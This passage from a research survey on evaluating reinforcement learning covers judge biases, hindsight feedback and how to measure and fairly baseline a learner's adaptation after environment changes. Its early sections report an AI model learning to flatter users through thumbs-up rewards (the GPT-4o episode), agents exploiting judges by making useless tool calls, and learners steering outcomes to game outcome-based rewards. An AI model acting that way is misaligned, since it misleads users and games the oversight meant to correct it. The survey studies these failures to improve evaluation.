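A learner could easily exploit some of the judges' mistakes. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated the call that had just failed. Training on these judgements could therefore teach an agent to make useless tool calls. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often favoured the agent that completed the original plan.

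In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) proposes a way to measure this preference for longer runs. The test adds redundant steps to a copy of a correct run and asks the judge which version is better. The original is better by construction, so nobody has to label the pair, and the share of padded runs that the judge prefers measures the bias. KC defines the test for agents but reports results only for ordinary text answers, from one small judge. That judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi, with only 40 comparisons in each language. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of the English items, so anyone using such a judge should at least ask it in both orders.

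### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

People can also be unreliable judges, especially if they judge too soon. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

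OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

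The checks before release had much the same weakness as the reward. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and it did well on the automatic evaluations, but none of these measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

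Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI, in its first statement about the episode, said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". MONA would not have prevented the problem, because a flattering reply is a hack that takes only one step. The user is the overseer here, and the model learns what the user likes.

### Judging in hindsight

One remedy is to let people see the consequences before they give a rating. Waiting for the real consequences would take months, so Liang and colleagues proposed simulating them in a 2025 paper called *RLHS*. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the method shows overseers the simulated outcome of a model's action and then asks for feedback. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job and start a business:

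| Reply | Rating given immediately | Rating after a simulated three months |
|---|---|---|
| "Do it, you'll be brilliant" | 5 | 1 |
| "How long would your savings last?" | 3 | 4 |

Training on the immediate ratings makes the first reply more likely, while training on the later ratings makes the second reply more likely. When rating later, the rater no longer has to predict what the advice will lead to, so a confident tone influences the rating less.

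A simulated outcome is still a forecast, made by a model instead of the rater. If the simulator tends to predict good outcomes for people who follow their dreams, the flattering reply will again receive the higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly that basing the reward on outcomes again gives the learner a reason to steer them, as happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the loan decisions. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to keep basing the reward on the overseer's forecast and to help the overseer recognise flattery by other means.

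Which risk matters more depends on the task. A chatbot that gives a single piece of advice has little chance to manipulate a separate simulator but can easily flatter its users, so judging the advice in hindsight seems better. An agent that takes many steps has more opportunities to influence the outcome its judge will see, which strengthens the case for basing approval on the actions alone.

Anderson and colleagues argue that immediate ratings have other problems besides their timing. Only the user gives a rating, so if a chatbot encourages someone to break off contact with a friend, the friend has no say in the reward. The usual reward also limits the assistant to doing what the user asks. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through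 with them, and one that challenges them. The assistant would have to give its reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

They support the proposal with studies in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their well-being did not improve, and in which sycophantic models made users more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. These studies are evidence of a problem with current training, but the proposed mode is untested. It would also need the follow-up questionnaires mentioned in the first section, which simulation is meant to avoid.

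## Measuring how fast a learner adapts

Most of the experiments described so far kept the task fixed during training. In real use, tastes shift, roads close and popular shows leave the catalogue, so a learner that was doing well can suddenly do badly. Adaptation is how its performance changes with experience after such an event, with experience usually counted in steps. Different measures of adaptation speed often rank the same two learners differently.

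### Two learners after the same change

Suppose learner A is scoring 100 and learner B is scoring 65 when their environment changes. A's score falls to 60 and climbs steadily back to 100 over 4,000 steps. B's score falls to 55, climbs steadily back to 65 over 500 steps and stays there.

| Steps since the change | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 250 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 500 | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 65 |
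| 4,000 | 100 | 65 |

B's developer could truthfully claim that B recovers eight times faster than A, even though A never scores below B. B recovers faster partly because it gains points twice as fast, at one every 50 steps compared with one every 100 for A, and partly because it has a quarter as many points to regain, 10 compared with 40.

| Measure | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score straight after the change | 60 | 55 | A |
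| Fall from its own earlier level | 40 | 10 | B |
| Steps to reach a score of 70 | 1,000 | never | A |
| Steps to return to its own earlier level | 4,000 | 500 | B |
| Average score over 4,000 steps | 80 | 64.4 | A |
| Share of its own earlier average lost | 20% | 1% | B |
| Final score | 100 | 65 | A |
| Dynamic regret, if the best possible score is always 100 | 80,000 | 142,500 | A |

B scores higher than A only when the measure compares each learner with its own past performance. A is the better learner to use after the change.

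### What each measure leaves out

A learner's score immediately after a change depends on how well its old behaviour carries over, because it hasn't yet learned anything new. Research on transfer between tasks uses a similar measure called the jumpstart, which *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines as the gain in initial performance from earlier learning. A good initial score doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, changes to tools and changes to structure both caused initial losses of 36 to 37 points, but the agents recovered differently from each.

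Expressing a drop in performance as a percentage can make a weak learner look good. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published tests in which the colours in a simulated robot's surroundings changed. One method, SRM, lost about 12% of its success rate, falling from about 67% to 59%. Another, PIE-G, lost about 24%, falling from about 86% to 65%, but it still succeeded more often than SRM because it had started higher. Two other methods failed almost every time under both mild and severe colour changes, so their scores hardly varied, and someone could mistake that for robustness.

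The time each learner takes to reach a fixed threshold puts both on the same scale, but the result can depend on the threshold. A reaches 60 immediately and B after 250 steps, both reach 65 after 500, and only A reaches 70. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the measure can reflect either mastery of a task or generalisation to it, depending on the threshold. Evaluators should therefore fix the threshold before they see the curves. The threshold can also include a safety requirement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of the first time that satisfactory service exceeds 85% while the rate of violations stays below 1%.

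Averaging only over runs that reach the threshold can make an unreliable learner look fast. If one learner reaches 70 in one run out of ten, after 200 steps, and another reaches it in all ten, after 1,000 steps, the first looks five times faster. Reporting the share of runs that succeeded alongside the average shows the difference in reliability.

Measuring how long a learner takes to recover to its own level favors learners whose level is low, as learner B shows. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) found something similar in a ball-catching game, where it timed how long a learner took to reach a target based on its own final performance. The learner took about 133,000 steps with a high learning rate and about 500,000 with a low one, but the low rate led to slightly higher final performance (0.995 against 0.974).

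Measures of forgetting have the same weakness, because a learner that never mastered a task has little to lose on it. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) tested learners on a sequence of grid-world tasks. A method called DFF lost 0.10 of its success rate on earlier tasks, while the researchers' own method, TeLAPA, lost 0.30. But DFF had learned only 9% of the tasks to the required level, compared with 50% for TeLAPA. The required level was 90% of the average best success rate of learners trained from scratch. When tasks were repeated, TeLAPA needed 3.35 million steps to reach that level and DFF needed about 8 million.

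The area under the curve counts performance at every stage. The usual formula joins neighbouring evaluations with straight lines:

area = Σ ½(mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

Here mₖ is the score at step tₖ. For A, the area is ½(60 + 100) × 4,000 = 320,000. For B, it is 30,000 for the first 500 steps and 227,500 for the rest, or 257,500 in all. An evaluator who tested B only at the start and end would get 240,000 and miss its quick recovery. The comparison also depends on the length of the period. Over the first 500 steps, A averages 62.5 and B 60, but over 8,000 steps the averages are 90 and 64.7. Over a long enough period, the area becomes almost a measure of final performance, which by itself doesn't show how fast a learner adapted.

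A large area under the early part of the learning curve can come from learning quickly or from having learned something useful before. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in image classification, and the same method would work in reinforcement learning. The paper measured average accuracy over the first 20% of training on each new task, both for a network that had learned earlier tasks and for the same network restarted from random weights. On a task that required memorising random labels, the paper's network averaged 10.7% from scratch, compared with 12.1% for a standard method. With earlier experience, it averaged 16.1% and the standard method 14.2%. Its lead therefore came from earlier experience, not from learning faster in general. Measuring only from the start of the new task leaves out the earlier training, which is reasonable only if the designer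 would have done that training anyway.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for the environment as it is at each moment. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

Σ [V∗ₘ(s) − Vₘ(s)]

where the sum runs over episodes m, s is the starting state, V∗ₘ is the best expected return available in that episode and Vₘ is the learner's own.

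Suppose the change was a road closure and engineers gradually repaired the road, so that the best possible score fell to 60 and rose back to 100 over 4,000 steps. A would then have no regret, because no learner could have scored higher at any point, and its slow recovery would be due entirely to the pace of the repairs. B's regret would be 62,500, which is also the difference between their regrets in the table and between their areas. When two learners face the same changes over the same period, dynamic regret therefore ranks them in the same order as the area does, but it also shows how much of each fall in score was avoidable.

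### Three measures in a drifting environment

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, studied how randomly a learner should act when its environment keeps changing. Randomness helps the learner find a new solution after a change but reduces its reward while conditions are stable. Their method increases randomness when the learner's value predictions become less accurate. They added it to four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, and tested them on 12 simulated tasks. Every learner faced the same changes at the same points in training.

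They report three numbers:

- Normalised area is the area under the learner's curve divided by the area for SAC on unchanging versions of the same group of tasks.
- Drop area is 1 minus the learner's area with changes divided by its own area without them.
- Recovery time is the number of steps from each abrupt change until the learner is back at its earlier level, added up over all changes and divided by the total number of training steps.

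The results below are for abrupt changes in two groups of robot simulations, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym. The recovery times are averages over the tasks in each group.

| Learner | Normalised area | Drop area | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, MuJoCo | 0.67 | 33% | 11.9% |
| SAC with the new method, MuJoCo | 0.87 | 30% | 6.5% |
| PPO, MuJoCo | 0.66 | 25% | 10.1% |
| PPO with the new method, MuJoCo | 0.69 | 27% | 6.8% |
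| SAC, Isaac Gym | 0.58 | 42% | 16.7% |
| PPO, Isaac Gym | 0.44 | 46% | 14.6% |

The last two rows resemble learners A and B. PPO returned to its earlier level sooner than SAC on five of the six Isaac Gym tasks, but its area was much lower.

The new method shortened recovery on every task with every algorithm, but its effect on the total damage from changes was less consistent. On MuJoCo, it nearly halved SAC's recovery time but reduced the drop area only from 33% to 30%. For PPO, the drop area rose slightly. Someone who saw only the recovery times would conclude that the method was equally good at limiting damage in both cases. The method also raised SAC's normalised area from 1.00 to 1.24 when nothing changed, so much of the gain in the table reflects better learning in general.

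Both area measures are ratios, so they depend on where the scale starts. If every score in the two-learner example were 100 points higher, A's drop area would be 10% instead of 20%, even though A behaved the same way. Luo reduces this problem by scoring random play as 0 and ideal play as 1.

Wang and colleagues derived their method from a bound on dynamic regret. At each step, the bound includes the term

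C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, λ is the weight on randomness, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is the cost of following the change too slowly and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the weight on randomness.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless left dynamic regret out of their experiments. Calculating it would require finding the best policy at every moment as a complex robot simulation changes, and they considered it more practical to report observable performance. Nonaka and colleagues could compare their learners with an optimal policy because their environments were tiny, with five actions and five steps per episode.

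### Detecting a change from reward alone

A learner can respond to a change by restarting, which means discarding some or all of what it has learned. Nonaka and colleagues started from an algorithm that restarts on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed. Their alternative decides when to restart by looking only at reward:

1. The learner records how many episodes it takes to settle on a policy the first time. This becomes the length of a window.
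2. It keeps three totals: the reward in the first window, while it was still learning (L), the reward in the latest window (C), and the highest reward in any window so far (B).
3. If there is time for n more windows, continuing should earn about nC. Restarting should earn L while it relearns and B in each later window. The learner restarts if

nC < L + (n − 1)B

Suppose a learner earns L = 20 in the first window after a restart and B = 100 in each window after that, and its reward has now fallen to C = 70 per window. With ten windows left, the learner restarts, because restarting would earn 920 (20 + 9 × 100) and continuing would earn 700. With two windows left, it continues, because continuing would earn 140 and restarting only 120.

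This rule, combined with restarts that keep part of the old knowledge, reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a harder environment with abrupt changes. The experiments covered only these two kinds of environment, with five trials each. The rule also assumes that the learner can reach its old best level again, which may be false if the environment has become permanently worse.

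Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would miss a change that doesn't lower the learner's reward. For instance, a delivery robot wouldn't detect a new shortcut, because its old route would earn as much as before, but its dynamic regret would start to rise.

### Adapting to the proxy or to the target

A change can also harm the target objective without lowering the reward. Suppose listeners to the podcast app grow tired of sensational shows but keep clicking on them. A restart rule based on clicks would not detect this. Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the joint distribution of the state, observation, action, next state and reward. If none of these variables records satisfaction, the listeners' growing tired of the shows doesn't count as a shift.

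For the same reason, a curve drawn in proxy reward shows only how fast a learner adapts to the proxy. Suppose a popular history series leaves the app, and two recommenders, C and D, have to replace it. Both are trained on minutes of listening, and the owner wants users to be satisfied six months later. In these invented figures, the satisfaction column gives the share of users who would be satisfied in six months if the app kept that day's policy:

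| Day | C: minutes | C: satisfied | D: minutes | D: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 70% | 40 | 70% |
| 0 | 30 | 60% | 30 | 60% |
| 10 | 40 | 55% | 33 | 63% |
| 30 | 40 | 55% | 40 | 70% |

C fills the gap with sensational shows, while D looks for another good series. C recovers its minutes three times as fast as D. Satisfaction recovers within 30 days under D, but under C it ends lower than it was on the day of the change. An evaluator who applied any measure in this section to minutes alone would rate C as better than D or equal to it.

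To find out which recommender adapted to the target, the owner has to measure the delayed outcome for at least a sample of users. The owner could save a copy of the policy at a few important moments, such as just before the change, just after it and when minutes have recovered, then assign a random group of users to each copy for six months and ask how satisfied they are. Surveying everyone six months after the change isn't enough, because by then they will have used many later versions of the policy. The comparison must include people who leave the app, since they are probably the least satisfied.

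This comparison requires many respondents. With 400 answers per group, the difference between 70% and 65% satisfied has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a real fall of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 2,500 answers per group, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is precise enough to check a few points on the curve but probably not to plot it day by day. The results also arrive six months late, so they can be used to test a claim about past adaptation but not to guide the learner while it adapts.

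In a simulator, the designer can measure how fast a learner adapts without waiting for the real long-term outcome. The designer programs the target reward into the simulator, trains the learner only on the proxy, and plots both rewards after each change. The traffic and pandemic simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used to study reward hacking already calculate both. If the simulator is small enough, the designer can also compute the best policy for the target and measure the learner's dynamic regret against it.

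The test has to include changes that alter the relationship between proxy and target. If simulated users always enjoy whatever they listen to, a recommender that quickly recovers lost listening time will also appear to recover user satisfaction. The designer therefore needs some evidence of how satisfaction and listening time diverge in real users, which again requires measuring the delayed outcome for some of them.

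## Baselines for a claim of faster adaptation

A learner can score well after a change for reasons that have little to do with how it learns. The new task may be easy, the old behaviour may still work, or the learner may have had more practice beforehand than the learners it is compared with. A well-chosen baseline tests one of these explanations.

### What each baseline rules out

Suppose a new learner averages 72 points over the first 10,000 steps after a change, and its developer runs six baselines on the same change. The scores are invented:

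| Baseline | Score | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 20 | Almost any behaviour earns points |
| Frozen copy of the learner | 58 | The old behaviour still works |
| Standard algorithm trained from scratch | 45 | The new task is quick to learn |
| The learner, restarted at the change | 47 | Starting again would work as well |
| Ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning | 70 | Any learner with the same practice would do as well |
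| Oracle that knows what changed | 80 | None, but it shows how much room is left |

The learner beats the random policy by 52 points, but its frozen copy beats it by 38, so learning after the change accounts for only 14. The developer could truthfully report a lead of 27 points over training from scratch, even though the new method beats ordinary fine-tuning by only about 2.

A random-policy baseline matters most when random play doesn't score zero. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which a paddle catches falling balls. Random play catches 20% of the balls and perfect play catches all of them, so a learner that catches half has closed only three eighths of the gap between random and perfect play.

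In the table, the restarted learner does about as well as the standard algorithm, so the new algorithm isn't much faster in itself. Its lead comes from what it kept from earlier training. A restarted learner sometimes does better than one that keeps its earlier training, because long training can leave a neural network less able to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

### Meta-learning and ordinary fine-tuning

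Meta-learning means training on many tasks so as to become quick at learning new ones. A simpler alternative is to train one policy on all the tasks together and then continue training it on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, suspected that meta-learning had looked good because researchers tested it on variations of one task, such as the same simulated robot with different friction. They compared fine-tuning with three meta-learning methods on tasks that differed more:

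- Reptile searches for starting parameters from which a few training steps work well on any task.
- PEARL condenses recent experience into a short code, which the policy takes as an input.
- RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts over several attempts at a task.

| Benchmark | Pretraining | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen (one game) | 100 to 10,000 levels, 100 million steps | 20 new levels, 2 million steps each | Fine-tuning learned fastest and finished highest. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve. |
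| RLBench (robot arm) | 10 tasks | 5 new tasks, one at a time, with 0 to 2 demonstrations | Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and better than PEARL. |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 new games, 100,000 steps each | Results varied by game, and training from scratch was competitive. |

On RLBench, PEARL began at the same level as fine-tuning and Reptile and stayed there. Mandi and colleagues conclude that its score came from pretraining, not adaptation, which is what a frozen-policy baseline is meant to reveal. Without demonstrations, training from scratch did much worse than fine-tuning on RLBench. On Atari, Reptile pretrained on ten games beat training from scratch at Assault but fell behind it at Ms Pacman and Beam Rider. Comparing only pretrained methods would not have shown that pretraining was often no help.

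The comparison between fine-tuning and Reptile is the cleanest, because both keep updating the network's parameters on the new task. PEARL and RL² were tested without such updates, which helped similar methods in other research that Mandi and colleagues cite. Every task was also recognisable from a single observation, so the learners never had to work out a hidden goal, which is what PEARL and RL² are designed to do. The results make fine-tuning a necessary baseline for visibly different tasks, but they don't establish that it would do better when the goal is hidden. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten tasks may be too few for good pretraining on RLBench or Atari.

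### When pretraining pays for itself

The cost of pretraining, which a learning curve for the new task leaves out, can be counted in steps. Take the 100 million steps of pretraining and the 2 million steps per new level from the Procgen test, and suppose that the pretrained policy needs only 0.1 million steps to match what a learner from scratch achieves in 2 million. Pretraining then saves 1.9 million steps per task, and it pays for itself when the number of tasks exceeds

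100/(2 − 0.1) ≈ 52.6

so from the 53rd task onwards. If the environment changes once a month, that takes almost four and a half years. If the pretrained policy needs 1 million steps per task, the two approaches break even at 100 tasks.

Steps don't always take the same resources. If pretraining takes place in a simulator and a step on the real task takes ten times the resources, six tasks are enough to make up for the pretraining. But a designer who tries ten versions of the pretraining has used a billion steps, which raises the figure to 527 tasks if all steps count equally, before subtracting the steps used to tune the learner that starts from scratch. A company may value speed enough to want the pretrained policy anyway, because a slow recovery loses customers, but the reported total should still include the pretraining.

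When two methods use the same amount of pretraining, a comparison of how fast they adapt doesn't need to account for it. This is one reason ordinary pretraining is a better baseline for meta-learning than training from scratch.

### Tuning on a small part of a lifetime

Every learner has hyperparameters, which are settings its designer chooses, such as the learning rate and the share of random actions. Researchers usually try many combinations over the full length of an experiment and report the best one. Someone who wants to run a learner for years can't do this, because each combination would take years to test.

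Mesbahi and colleagues therefore allowed tuning on only k percent of the lifetime. With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, each combination runs for 100,000 steps. The best one then runs for the full 10 million without further adjustment.

| Task | Algorithm | What changes | Lifetime (steps) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching balls | DQN | Two parts of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps | 10 million | 1 |
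| Balancing a pole | DQN | Nothing | 10 million | 1 |
| Four-legged robot | SAC | The task switches from walking to running halfway through | 1 million | 1 |
| Collecting items on a grid (Jelly Bean World) | DQN | Some rewards switch between −1 and 2 every 150,000 steps | 1.5 million | 20 |

The standard algorithms did poorly under this rule. They often learned faster at first than the same algorithms with default or fully tuned settings, but then fell behind. The robot quickly learned to walk but then learned almost nothing about running. Mesbahi and colleagues tried three ways of picking the best combination for catching balls and balancing the pole, and none prevented the decline.

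Short tuning favours settings that bring quick gains. In the ball game, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, whereas tuning over the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. For the pole, it selected 1% random actions instead of 10%. Since the pole task never changes, the decline there can't be a failure to adapt to a new task. Someone who saw a similar decline on a changing task could easily blame the changes.

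Several methods for preserving plasticity helped, but none helped in every environment. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked consistently on the pole task but was less effective than the other methods in Jelly Bean World. A penalty for moving away from the initial parameters worked best in Jelly Bean World but worsened the robot's performance.

These results show that a learner tuned over its full lifetime has an advantage that a deployed one won't have. If a new method needs such tuning to beat its baselines, its lead may disappear when it is deployed. The results don't prove that the standard algorithms are incapable of long-term learning, since their performance improved as the tuning period grew.

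*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which extends this research and shares several of its authors, lists poor tuning among the suggested causes of lost plasticity. It tests learners in a grid world where they see only their immediate surroundings. Methods for preserving plasticity helped somewhat, but giving the learner a memory helped more, and even learners with memory did worse than search baselines. In a world like this, a standard algorithm without memory is a weak baseline, however well the designer tunes it.

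Real differences between methods may also not show up in a short test. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, propose moving the least useful parts of a network slightly back towards random values at regular intervals. On ten separate robot-arm tasks, 2 million steps were too few for standard training to lose much plasticity, so the methods they compared performed about equally well. They therefore ran a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps and changed the floor's friction every 20 million. Their method was the only one whose policy did not collapse in any of its 15 runs.

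That result depends partly on defining a collapse as a lasting fall of at least 8,000 points. With a threshold of 10,000, two older methods had no collapses either. McCutcheon and colleagues also deliberately collected little experience before each update, as a stress test. They found that standard training collapsed later when it collected more, so a baseline with more experience per update would have been harder to beat. A long sequence of tasks isn't enough on its own to separate methods, because nearly all of them did equally well on 200 easy image-recognition tasks in a row.

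### Does the true causal model adapt fastest?

Some claims of faster adaptation are based on a theory of why a learner should adapt quickly. In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that, among models of the same data, the one with the correct causal structure adapts fastest. Their conjecture is about models that predict data, but the same idea could apply to a policy that relies on such a model.

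Suppose a podcast app offers 20 kinds of show, and the kind it recommends, X, influences the kind the user plays, Y. A causal model learns how often the app recommends each kind and what users play after each recommendation. An anticausal model learns how often users play each kind and what the app had probably recommended before each play. Both can fit the existing records perfectly. If the app changes its mix of recommendations, the causal model has to update only the 20 numbers for X, while the anticausal model must update 20 for Y and 400 for X given Y.

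Counting parameters doesn't prove that the causal model will learn faster, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out. They used a standard result about training by small steps. Let δ be the squared distance between a model's parameters before the change and the parameters that fit the new data. After T samples, the expected error is at most

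(δ/c + cB²)/(2√T)

where c sets the learning rate and B limits the size of the gradients. Since B is the same for both models, the one with the smaller δ has the better guarantee. When the cause changes, Le Priol and colleagues proved that δ is at least K times as large for the anticausal model, where K is the number of categories. In the podcast example, that is a factor of at least 20.

A change in the effect can reverse the order. Suppose a fault makes the app play shows from a fixed random mix, whatever it recommended. The causal model makes a separate prediction for each of the 20 recommendations, and all 20 have to move to the new mix. The anticausal model has only one distribution that has to move to the new mix. Its 20 backward predictions also need correcting, but the size of those corrections doesn't depend on what the new mix is. If the new mix is far enough from what users played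 before, the causal model's 20 moves add up to more than the anticausal model's changes, so the anticausal model starts closer to its target.

Simulation results were consistent with this analysis. Le Priol and colleagues drew 100 random starting distributions with 20 categories and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. When they drew the distributions as in the original conjecture, the causal model adapted faster than the anticausal model after changes to the cause and slower after changes to the effect. Averaged over equal numbers of both changes, the causal model was still faster. With sparser distributions, it was slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect.

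The conjecture therefore does not hold in general, though the causal model may still be a good choice if most changes affect causes. An experiment that changed only causes would have seemed to confirm the conjecture, so a fair test has to include the kinds of change for which the theory looks weakest.

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) later compared models of 10 and 20 variables. Causal models adapted considerably faster than models that predict each variable from all the others, but only slightly faster than models with some other built-in structure. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using fewer inputs. Some of the difference could also come from the step size, which was the same for all models during adaptation and may have suited some better than others. Le Priol and colleagues tuned it for each model.

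Scherrer and colleagues also compared training that updated the whole causal model after a change with a form of oracle that updated only the part the researchers knew had changed. Knowing what had changed helped little when data was plentiful, because both versions made nearly the same update, but restricting the update could speed up adaptation when there were few samples. Better detection of changes would therefore help a learner most when data is scarce.

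### Equal tuning and enough runs

Tuning can also distort a comparison through chance. Each run of a learning program starts from a seed, a number that determines its random choices. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO with one seed per combination of settings and then tested the chosen settings on new seeds. The task was to swing up a two-part pendulum, and lower scores are better:

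| Tuning method | Score on the tuning seed | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| DEHB, an automatic tuning program | 70.6 | 341.3 |

DEHB looks better on the tuning seed and much worse on new ones. A researcher who reports a new method on its tuning seeds and the baselines on new seeds can therefore reverse the true ranking. Using three tuning seeds almost closed the gap for random search (88.2 against 98.8), but using more than three often made the search harder without improving the result. On more complex tasks, DEHB was the most reliable of the methods tested.

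Published settings can result from very different amounts of tuning. Eimer and colleagues found that one established algorithm's settings for Procgen came from 810 training runs. With at most 64 runs, the tuning method DEHB produced settings that generally did as well or better. They also warn that recommended settings typically transfer poorly to new environments. If a developer tunes a new method on the test environment and leaves the baselines at their defaults, the comparison partly measures the tuning. The reward needs the same care, because experts who adjust it while watching one algorithm can overfit it to that algorithm.

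Learners should also get the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one learner explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the explorer looks like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

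More runs let the test detect smaller differences. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two learners is about ±15 points with five runs each and ±5 with thirty. Many papers instead draw bands of one standard error around each curve. With five runs, such a band has only about a 63% chance of containing the true average, and a 95% interval would be 2.8 times as wide.

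### Equal access to information

A learner can also adapt faster because it receives more information than its baseline. If a podcast recommender receives survey answers about satisfaction and its baseline receives only minutes of listening, a faster recovery in satisfaction may be due to the surveys rather than the learning algorithm. The fair baseline is an ordinary algorithm that receives the same survey answers at the same time.

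The timing of rewards matters particularly for long-term goals. RL² takes the reward from each step as an input, and fine-tuning needs rewards to adjust the policy, so neither could use satisfaction measured after six months to adapt within the first weeks. A test meant to predict performance in real use should therefore delay the reward for every learner, even in a simulator.

Some advantages are less obvious. Tang and colleagues mention an earlier success in a foraging game where the learner was given its exact position during training and collected experience from many copies of the game at once. Other research has found that such parallel training reduces plasticity loss, so it can hide the problem that a test of long-term adaptation is meant to measure. Scherrer and colleagues gave one of their causal models the true causal graph but also tested one that had to learn the graph from data,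 which shows how much the extra information helped.

### A recent claim: METTA

The same checks apply to *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a recent meta-learning system. Its policy uses a small neural network as memory, which is trained further during each attempt at a task, even after the main training has ended. The policy can also draw on stored summaries of earlier attempts. On robot-arm tasks from families it had never practised, METTA succeeded more than half the time and beat earlier meta-learning methods by up to about 40 percentage points.

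The comparison is fair in that all methods had the same amount of experience within each benchmark, the same training and test tasks, and five seeds. However, the baselines ran with the default settings from their public code, including benchmark-specific settings where these existed. METTA used nearly the same learning settings on every benchmark, which makes heavy tuning to each one less likely, but Najar and colleagues don't report how they chose those settings. Tuning alone probably can't explain a lead of 40 points, but it might explain smaller ones.

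In a maze where only the goal gives a reward, METTA needed an average of 195 steps per episode, while the rival method ECET needed 427. This gap is far larger than the variation between runs. METTA also covered 45% of the maze, compared with 25% for ECET, but ECET's coverage varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to more than 40 percentage points.

More importantly, Najar and colleagues didn't compare METTA with training from scratch or with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. Mandi and colleagues cite a study on the same robot-arm benchmarks in which fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML, two of METTA's baselines. Fine-tuning might still fail here, because METTA had only 12,500 steps on each new task (25 attempts of 500 steps), while the learners in Mandi and colleagues' own study had 100,000 on Atari and 2 million on Procgen. METTA may well be better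 with so little experience, but its published results don't include that comparison.

Najar and colleagues ran something close to a frozen-policy baseline by switching off the memory's self-training while keeping the stored summaries. This made little difference on the robot-arm benchmark ML10, where the goal is visible, but sharply reduced success on new tasks in the maze. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the version without self-training was much worse on the first attempt and still behind after 25. These comparisons are more informative than those with outside methods because the rest of the system stayed the same. They are good evidence that the self-training memory helps when a learner has to discover the goal, and they are consistent with the objection that Mandi and colleagues tested only tasks that a learner could recognise at once.

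### A protocol for testing the claim

The following steps build on the tuning recipe by Eimer and colleagues and add the checks that a claim about adaptation needs.

1. Write down the claim before running anything. It should name the learner, the kinds of change, the measure of adaptation, the period it covers and any threshold.
2. Choose the changes and divide them into one set for tuning and another for testing. Include changes that should favour the baselines, and some that alter the relationship between the proxy reward and the target objective.
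3. Give every learner the same observations, rewards, reward delays, demonstrations and number of parallel copies. If one learner needs extra information, add a baseline that receives it too.
4. Run all six baselines. Leave one out only for a stated reason, such as an oracle that would be impossible to build.
5. Tune every learner with the same search method and the same number of runs, on an early part of the lifetime only. If the best value of a setting lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and search again.
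6. Fix the settings, then run every learner on the test changes with new seeds. Count steps, not episodes.
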